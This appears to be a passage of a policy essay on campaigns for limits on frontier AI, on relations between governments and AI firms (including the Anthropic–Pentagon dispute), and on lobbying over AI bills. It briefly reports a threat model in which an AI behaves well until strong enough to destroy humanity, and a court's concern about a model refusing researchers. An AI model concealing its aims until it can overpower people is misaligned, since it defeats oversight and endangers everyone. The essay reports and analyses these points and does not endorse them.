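In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that "nothing in our proposal supports causing accidents to happen". They also deny that it supports allowing accidents in any morally relevant sense. Everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. Someone allows an accident in the morally relevant sense if, for example, people would ordinarily expect him to help and he knows he could have prevented it. In the original paper, they also said that preventing a particular accident may well be right, because it avoids the harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

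The reply deals with causing accidents better than with allowing them. According to the original paper, supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident over licensing before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Choosing a rule partly for that reason is closer to allowing accidents than the reply suggests, though it isn't sabotage.

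A policy that depends on accidents might tempt somebody to cause one, even if no supporter of a ban would. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that governments would relax if AI incidents became rare. Anyone who wanted the restrictions to continue could arrange incidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and after a very large one it might be too late to control the technology. They worry most that no serious warning may come. AI systems caused visible incidents in 2026, but a system capable of destroying humanity might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

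A warning might not slow the race between developers or states either. According to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of disaster does not reduce the incentive to win when winner and loser would suffer equally. For example, suppose winning the race is worth 8 points, losing is worth nothing, and whoever wins has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that does 100 points of damage to each side. Winning is then worth 8 − 3 = 5 and losing 0 − 3 = −3, a difference of 8. If an accident convinces both sides that a catastrophe would do 1,000 points of damage to each, winning is worth −22 and losing −30, and the difference is still 8.

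An accident could even speed up the race. If one side puts its own risk at 2% and its rival's at 3%, the same change raises the advantage of winning from 9 points to 18, because losing now means trusting a dangerous rival when much more is at stake.

The result depends on assuming that somebody will win the race. If both sides can stop, as in the stag hunt, a frightening accident makes a truce more attractive. The model also allows for an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by holding developers liable. An accident would then help campaigners mainly by leading to a new law, and much less by scaring developers into restraint.

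### Building on job losses

Sterri and Skjelbred would build a movement on unemployment instead. They expect AI to replace workers in many occupations, and if this happens quickly, people will lose jobs faster than they can retrain. Some may not retrain at all, because they expect AI to take their next job too. Companies can't easily dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. It would also affect unions, small businesses and other groups that take little interest in AI safety, and the labour movement could coordinate across countries. To protect jobs, these groups would demand a freeze on AI capabilities, which would incidentally protect humanity from extinction.

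The case also depends on timing, since dangerous AI might arrive before AI has taken many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need enormous investment and investors want profitable products, so widespread automation should come first. This is a reasonable guess, but investors have often funded technologies for years in the hope of later profits, and a developer could use its best models internally before selling them.

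Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might favour faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. Workers, they write, "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". If automation is gradual, displaced workers can find new kinds of work, governments can calm them with small concessions, and those who lose their jobs may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

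Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and could backfire. Unemployed experts might be more willing to misuse AI, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and international tension could make war more likely. Slowing automation would avoid these dangers, but they think it would be hard to build a coalition for that before workers feel threatened. A ban on using AI would also leave companies free to keep developing it, so much stronger systems would enter the economy all at once when the ban ended.

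Their moral defence is that society usually lets firms replace workers with machines, given proper notice, because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. This defence doesn't apply well to someone who opposes unemployment support so that workers will rebel. That person is using the workers' suffering as a tool, whereas an employer who automates a warehouse isn't trying to make them suffer. Someone who plans to stop automation also can't appeal to its long-run benefits.

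Workers would also have little reason to trust people who had helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that one part of the AI safety community could speed up automation while another built alliances with labour. They concede that the plan might defeat itself if people found out about it, and publishing it in a journal makes that more likely.

Even without any deception, angry workers may not ask for limits on frontier training. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) cites research finding that citizens facing automation want more than compensation. Some want to slow technological change and regulate AI, depending on what they think they and society stand to gain. So far, unions have mostly bargained over workplace issues. In a Eurofound study cited by *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), 20% of European service-sector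 unions reported a collective agreement covering AI, and 42% were in related talks. For example, such agreements let writers refuse to use AI or let Danish cleaners challenge an algorithm's decisions. These protections don't limit frontier training, and they may be the small concessions that Sterri and Skjelbred expect to weaken a movement.

### Why labour unrest might not produce a ban

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in an industry. Unrest has usually delayed automation instead. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought the introduction of machinery in the nineteenth century, lost. Their best counterexample is New Jersey, where a law that Cappelen and colleagues attribute to worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. But New Jersey loses very little when drivers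 in Pennsylvania fill their own tanks.

Frontier AI is different because of the international race to build it, which is the basis of their objection about borders. If unrest led Europe to ban frontier AI, the United States and China could carry on, and their faster growth would tempt Europe to lift its ban. Angry American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unemployment to rise in many countries at once. If it does, workers in each country could press their own government, which could make several governments more willing to accept a treaty. Such pressure would work less well in China, where workers can't form independent unions, although Chinese leaders do worry about unrest.

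Fast automation would also make AI harder to withdraw, bringing the points of no return that Cappelen and colleagues described closer. They don't know whether this outweighs the extra support for a ban. It would probably make removing existing systems harder than forbidding stronger ones, since a hospital could keep its current software under a freeze. But rapid deployment also brings developers more revenue and more customers who would oppose restrictions, so opposition would grow along with the movement.

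They want someone to find a way to test the idea. Researchers could compare regions where AI destroys jobs quickly with regions where it destroys them slowly, and ask residents whether they want limits on training more powerful models. If residents of the hardest-hit regions mostly asked for benefits and retraining instead, that would be strong evidence against the labour strategy.

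## Do governments and AI firms want the same things?

Officials might side with AI firms for several reasons, and a campaign for limits on AI would need a different plan for each. Firms may have captured the state, so that officials put the firms' aims ahead of their own. The state may instead be using the firms, in which case officials get their way when the two disagree. Or their interests may overlap, in which case the alliance lasts only as long as the overlap. Getting corporate money out of politics would help against capture, but it would do little about a government that wants fast AI development for its own reasons.

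Cases where officials and firms agree can't settle which reading is right. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". If a government gives companies something it already wanted to give them, neither side has shown any power, because there was no resistance to overcome. Disputes are more informative, though there were fewer of them in American AI policy in 2025.

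### What firms asked for and what they got

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024. Biden's order had required companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which made American "dominance" in AI the goal and told his advisers to write an action plan. Investors who backed Trump may well have wanted the repeal, but formal submissions on AI policy can't have prompted it, because the White House didn't invite them until February 2025.

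The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all submitted requests in March, and before the plan appeared, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said her coalition expected it to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth".

| Request | Who made it | What the plan offered |
|---|---|---|
| Power and faster permits for data centres | All three | Most of it |
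| More use of AI by government | All three | Most of it |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Better enforcement, including checks on where chips end up |
| Government testing of models for security risks | Anthropic | Testing by a Commerce Department centre, with no duty on developers to take part |

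Kak was about half right. Companies did best on data centres and government contracts, which officials also wanted. They got nothing in the plan on copyright, although Trump supported their position in his speech that day. Trump also signed an order against "woke AI", under which agencies should buy only models they consider ideologically neutral. None of the three companies had asked for that. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to both Trump and the industry, says the order will probably encourage developers to train models that praise him.

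In December 2025, after Congress had declined to stop states from regulating AI, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. OpenAI and Google had wanted a single federal rulebook, but an executive order can't repeal state laws, so they got a promise of lawsuits against those laws instead. Anthropic disagreed with the two companies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

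People from the industry held important posts throughout. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who had worked at the AI company Scale AI, ran the White House science office. Mills wanted to know what such people did in office, and here Trump's orders document their role. His January 2025 order put Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser in charge of the action plan, and his December order told Sacks and Kratsios to draft legislation to override state laws. People with industry backgrounds therefore shaped the policy, but Trump might have chosen the same one without them, since he had campaigned on much of it before appointing them.

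By March 2026, according to Dispatches, Trump was adding some protection for children and for households worried about electricity bills, because voters were uneasy about the technology companies before the midterm elections. He still wanted to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that his June voluntary testing scheme put the National Security Agency in charge. Overlapping interests explain most of this record without assuming that firms had captured the government. Officials gave firms what served growth and national strength, added a few things that served the president, and made concessions to voters where AI was becoming a political problem.

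### Anthropic's two exceptions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is harder to explain by shared interests, although the two had worked together closely. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, OpenAI and xAI would do similar work.

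Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

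In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the exclusions on different grounds. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he accepted that fully autonomous systems might one day be essential to national defence, but said current models were too unreliable. He had offered to help the department improve them, but it had not accepted.

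The department's best argument was that Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and that a supplier's chief executive should not add a further veto, which Hegseth did not want. Konwinski similarly complained that Anthropic had assumed certain decisions were its to make. The department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials phone the company in real time if they needed an exception.

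Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

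Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and banned every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others began removing Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memorandum in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

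### What the other companies did

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but planned to run the models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff involved. The written limit on weapons is narrower than it first appears, because it stops AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening them later would not change the limit.

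On 2 March OpenAI announced that it had added a clause against tracking Americans through data bought from private companies, a practice that had been one of Amodei's main worries. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft sides with AI startup Anthropic in legal fight with Pentagon*. Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems.

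These rivals took Anthropic's business, but much of the industry opposed punishing it. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* reports that Microsoft asked the California court to suspend the designation and that 37 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their own names. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from four technology trade associations, including TechNet. It also lists another whose signatories include Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan.

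Self-interest explains some of this support. Microsoft had built products for the military on Claude and would have had to rebuild them at once, and any supplier might be the next to displease the government. But if the industry had captured the state, this much opposition would probably have stopped Hegseth, and it didn't. Michael was an Uber executive before he joined the Pentagon, which is another reason not to infer officials' policies from their backgrounds.

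The capture theory could still hold if OpenAI or xAI had captured the Pentagon to get rid of a competitor. Both gained contracts, but nobody has yet produced evidence that either asked for the designation.

In a private memo to his staff, which the press obtained, Amodei wrote that the department disliked Anthropic because it hadn't supported Trump and because it had supported AI regulation. If he was right, officials were penalising a company partly for favouring limits on AI, which is almost the reverse of capture. But he wrote the memo on the evening of the ban, and he was not a neutral observer.

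### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under the older law. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that nobody had disputed Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't alter Claude or switch it off once the military had installed it. She accepted that the department could buy AI from any supplier it chose.

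Thayer (2026) argued against her decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that any person might manipulate a system, and the majority held that it applies even if that person intends no harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and accepted that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The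 dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

The courts also disagreed about the motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington majority attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal link to Anthropic's public criticism. If the majority is right, Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, and AI companies that only criticise the government or call for limits have less to fear. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for talking about the dangers of its own technology. Seventeen former security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, told the Washington court that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens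 Federal AI Procurement*.

For now, Lin's order still blocks the designation she struck down and the related bans at other agencies, but the Department of War may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was close to finishing the move away from Anthropic. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

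Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's technology. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. By 1 December Anthropic was offering a newer version to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some of the organisations in an earlier trial said they had found at least 129,000 software flaws in four months, though Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

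The dispute is more consistent with the state using AI firms than with the firms having captured the state. Officials wanted to use Claude's abilities on their own terms and were willing to hurt one of the country's leading developers to do so. But their control had limits. They never invoked the Defense Production Act, they lost in one court, and they accepted written restrictions from OpenAI.

The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove two restrictions on how the military could use its models, but neither side was arguing about whether to build more capable AI. Amodei boasted that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four developers, including Anthropic. People who worry about advanced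 AI risk sometimes hope that governments will stand up to AI companies, but in this case the government did so to loosen limits on the use of AI.

### Selling chips to China

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, wants to sell them in China, while many American security officials want China to have fewer of them. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with Biden-era export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia expected to write off about $5.5 billion. In July, shortly after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia said the government would let it resume sales. The following month it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow exports of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

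This looks more like capture than anything in the Anthropic dispute. One company lobbied the president in person and got a policy that security hawks in both parties opposed. But the meeting took place during trade talks in which the US wanted China to release rare earths, and officials linked the chips to that bargain. The payments don't fit capture theory very well either, because Stigler expected industries to get favours from the state in return for votes and campaign resources, whereas Nvidia had to hand over a share of its sales.

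Nvidia did not get everything it wanted either. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which made American permission to sell it less valuable, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules again in November 2026. The record looks like a series of bargains between a president who wanted revenue and a trade deal, a company that wanted customers, and officials who wanted to slow a rival.

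AI firms wanted different things from the government on export controls, as they did on state laws. The developer Anthropic has lobbied for strict controls, and Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The controls also help Anthropic commercially, because it buys chips and competes with Chinese laboratories.

Officials can evidently overrule a very rich company when they believe the country's position against China depends on doing so. Campaigners for domestic limits have the harder task of persuading the same officials that safety matters as much.

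### States that don't answer to their companies

In China the government has shown much more clearly that it can overrule companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech shortly before. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer the public an AI service that could influence opinion, and the service's output must reflect "core socialist values". Companies do have some influence, since the final version of those rules was milder than the draft, but they clearly don't control the Chinese state.

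Beijing has used this independence to control speech and to spread AI quickly. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government was able to stop Ant Group in an afternoon, so it could probably stop a training run too. Xi has called for humans to stay in control of AI, but he has not limited how capable Chinese models may become. China is the best example of a state using its firms, and it shows that a government independent of companies can still oppose strict limits because it wants the growth and strength AI may bring.

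The UK is a less obvious case. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. More than two years later, the government still hasn't introduced a bill. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote its AI strategy of January 2025, and ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations, which could be read as evidence of capture. However, the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. They also wanted American companies to invest in British data centres.

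Britain's best-known frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so British ministers have less of a national champion to protect than their American counterparts do. Their position is closer to that of the Irish governments Culpepper described. Such a government may drop a bill before any company lobbies against it, much as Gary's leaders did with air pollution. Its interests overlap with the firms' partly because the firms can invest elsewhere, so the overlap itself reflects some corporate power. Cabinet papers could show whether British ministers held back their bill for this reason, but the government normally keeps them closed for 20 years.

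## Does industry influence decide which AI laws pass?

The British government never introduced its AI bill, so nobody can compare drafts to see which provisions companies persuaded it to remove. American legislators have introduced many AI bills, and several became law. But most bills fail, often without powerful opposition, so the failure of many AI bills is weak evidence that companies blocked them. It helps to know first how often business gets the policies it wants in American politics.

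### Whose wishes predict American policy

The most famous evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. The paper uses Gilens's collection of survey questions about 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens had estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Changes favoured by a fifth of affluent people were adopted about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for changes favoured by four-fifths. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, the preferences of people on middle incomes made almost no difference. If AI policy works the same way, public demand for limits will achieve little unless richer people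 or organised groups share it.

But affluent and middle-income Americans usually agree, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences influence policy. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) notes that the correlation between their preferences in these data is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. Gilens had earlier dealt with this by looking only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears in the combined data. Here is an invented example with four proposals.

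| Who likes it more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In the top two rows, the chance of passing rises from 30% to 40% as support among the poor rises. In the bottom two, it rises from 20% to 30%. But if we combine all four rows and sort them by support among the poor, the chance averages 30% at low, middle and high support, so the poor seem to have no influence. If we sort by support among the affluent instead, the chance rises from 20% to 30% to 40%.

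This doesn't prove that the poor have influence. The same numbers fit a country whose legislators listen only to the affluent, and also one whose legislators listen to everybody but where something else, such as business support, helps the proposals that the affluent happen to prefer. Enns himself thinks only that the income groups' preferences overlap too much in Gilens's data for anyone to tell whose preferences policy follows. The 2014 article used a different statistical method, but he found that its results depend heavily on how much error one assumes in the surveys.

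Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, instead counted how often each income group got its way. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, they found only 185 proposals on which most affluent people and most middle-income people took opposite sides. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and middle-income people on 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

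None of this is much evidence about billionaires, because a family at the 90th percentile earned only about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. His comparison between the public and business groups is more relevant to AI companies. In his model, the odds of adoption are about 22 times as high for the most popular proposals as for the least popular. They are about 11 times as high with the strongest business support as with the strongest business opposition, and the same comparison for groups with a mass membership gives about 3. The difference between the public and business figures is not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that both matter.

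However, pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so the data will contain few of the technical questions on which Culpepper expects business to win quietly.

### Lobbying against change and for it

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) took a random sample of 98 issues from lobbying in Washington around 2000, rather than from opinion polls, and followed each for four years. Policy didn't change on 58 of them, changed modestly on 13 and changed substantially on 27. Differences in resources, such as money and staff, explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

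Wealthy organisations often lobby on both sides of an issue. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that poor citizen groups frequently allied themselves with rich companies, and that rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side. In one case, nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% telephone tax that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised to defend the tax, and in May 2000 the House voted to repeal it with only two members against, but the repeal died in the Senate, which had other priorities. American banks also repeatedly failed to stop credit unions from expanding, because the credit unions had a friendly image and their own regulator.

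*Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 98 issues and found that business did much better than other groups when unopposed, which was rare. When opposed, it was less likely than citizen groups to get what it wanted. Labour unions did worse, losing to business on nine of the 11 issues where the two were on opposite sides. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a movement for limits on AI around unions.

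The president's position mattered more than money. Advocates of change had an estimated 24% chance of succeeding within two years if the administration stayed out, and a 6% chance if it defended existing policy. These estimates are the strongest general evidence that officials and firms together can block limits, although most of the estimated effect came from the officials.

A company's chances also depend on whether it is defending the status quo or seeking change. A company that opposes a new safety law can win if Congress runs out of time. One that wants Congress to override state AI laws has to get past the same obstacles that defeated the opponents of the telephone tax.

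The 98 issues predate super PACs and were all federal, whereas states pass most American AI laws. Baumgartner and colleagues warn against concluding that wealth is harmless, because existing policy reflects earlier victories by well-organised groups, which can keep those gains without winning again.

### What the companies spend

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for federal lobbying spending between July and September 2026. They reported spending $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at about $7.5 million. The totals differ because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying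 statute, which also means the companies' figures are not exactly comparable.

The growth is clear under either method. Anthropic, which had just registered to lobby, spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and exceeded $6 million in the first nine months of 2026. Older technology companies still tend to spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). However, much of that spending concerns app stores, tariffs and other matters unrelated to frontier AI.

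Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Lobbying filings can't show whether this is true, because they list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. For example, Anthropic's filings list export controls, which it wants to tighten. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026 ($3.53 million against $2.22 million), according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, said in the same article that the companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation.

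These are small sums for the companies involved. Nvidia is worth about $6 trillion and could pay for its record quarter of lobbying many times over. The federal totals also exclude lobbying in state capitals, spending by trade associations, and advertising. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign that month for a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. That is more than the three companies spent on federal lobbying in their record quarter.

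### What happened to the bills

The bills are better evidence than the spending. Four of the six below concern frontier developers. The other two are the Colorado act, which dealt mainly with discrimination, and the federal ban, which would have covered nearly every kind of state AI law.

| Bill | Who lobbied | What changed in the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz against; Anthropic critical, then mildly favourable | Legislators dropped a new state agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
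| Federal ban on state AI laws | Large technology companies for; Anthropic against | Senators tied it to broadband money, then tried to shorten it from ten years to five | Senate struck it out 99 to 1, July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic for; technology trade groups against | Legislators dropped outside audits | Governor signed it, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Leading the Future and trade groups against | Governor and legislators dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models and cut the fines | Governor signed it, December 2025 |
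| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Technology companies against; xAI sued | Legislators replaced many testing duties with notices | Governor signed the replacement, May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Trade groups want one national standard | A new draft would let stronger state laws stand | Not passed by early December 2026 |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Fifteen months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate that regulation was "essential", and the AI Now Institute treats the contrast as proof that the industry's support for rules was never sincere. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because frontier safety should be a federal matter. That position is coherent,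 but it is also convenient while Congress is passing no frontier safety laws. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it added that it wasn't certain.

The California legislature passed the bill despite the companies' opposition. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. AI Now blames "immense pressure" from industry. There was pressure, including from eight Democratic members of Congress who worried about California's "innovation economy", but some academics also opposed the bill, and it is unclear how much each influenced Newsom.

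A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It is clearly weaker than SB 1047, since it does not require a shutdown capability and lawmakers dropped the audit requirement before the final vote. But trade groups had opposed SB 53 as well, and California had no such law before, so the companies got only part of what they wanted. SB 53 also doesn't look like the kind of law Stigler expected industries to acquire, because its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, not their smaller rivals.

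The RAISE Act is the most informative case because it was weakened after New York's legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Leading the Future said the bill would slow American progress and help China win. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the legislature that removed the prohibition, brought the text close to SB 53 and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

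Colorado is the clearest example of officials and a company acting on the same side. The state's 2024 act tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), xAI and the federal Justice Department both challenged the act in court, and Colorado rewrote it before any judge had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". However, Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits may have only sped up a change that was coming anyway.

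Governors were central to all of these state cases. In Connecticut, too, a broad AI bill failed in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* attributes this to a trade association's campaign. All four governors are Democrats, so partisan loyalty to Trump doesn't explain their actions. A lobbyist who fails to persuade the legislature may still persuade the governor, and voters blame the governor if companies leave the state. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about presidents, though four governors are too few to generalise from.

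Delayed legislation can still pass. Connecticut, for example, passed a bipartisan AI bill in May 2026 that covers employment, consumer systems and young people. Baumgartner and colleagues found more policy change after four years than after two.

Sometimes companies try to choose which law they get. California's SB 813, which was gaining support in the spring of 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models as safe, much like the private regulators Ball proposed. Companies could then have used the certificate as a defence against lawsuits. AI Now says the bill would have let companies certify their own models, which is a little unfair. But the legal defence would have been worth far more to them than the cost of a disclosure report, and a developer could support a bill like this while truthfully saying that it wanted regulation.

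### The fight to override the states

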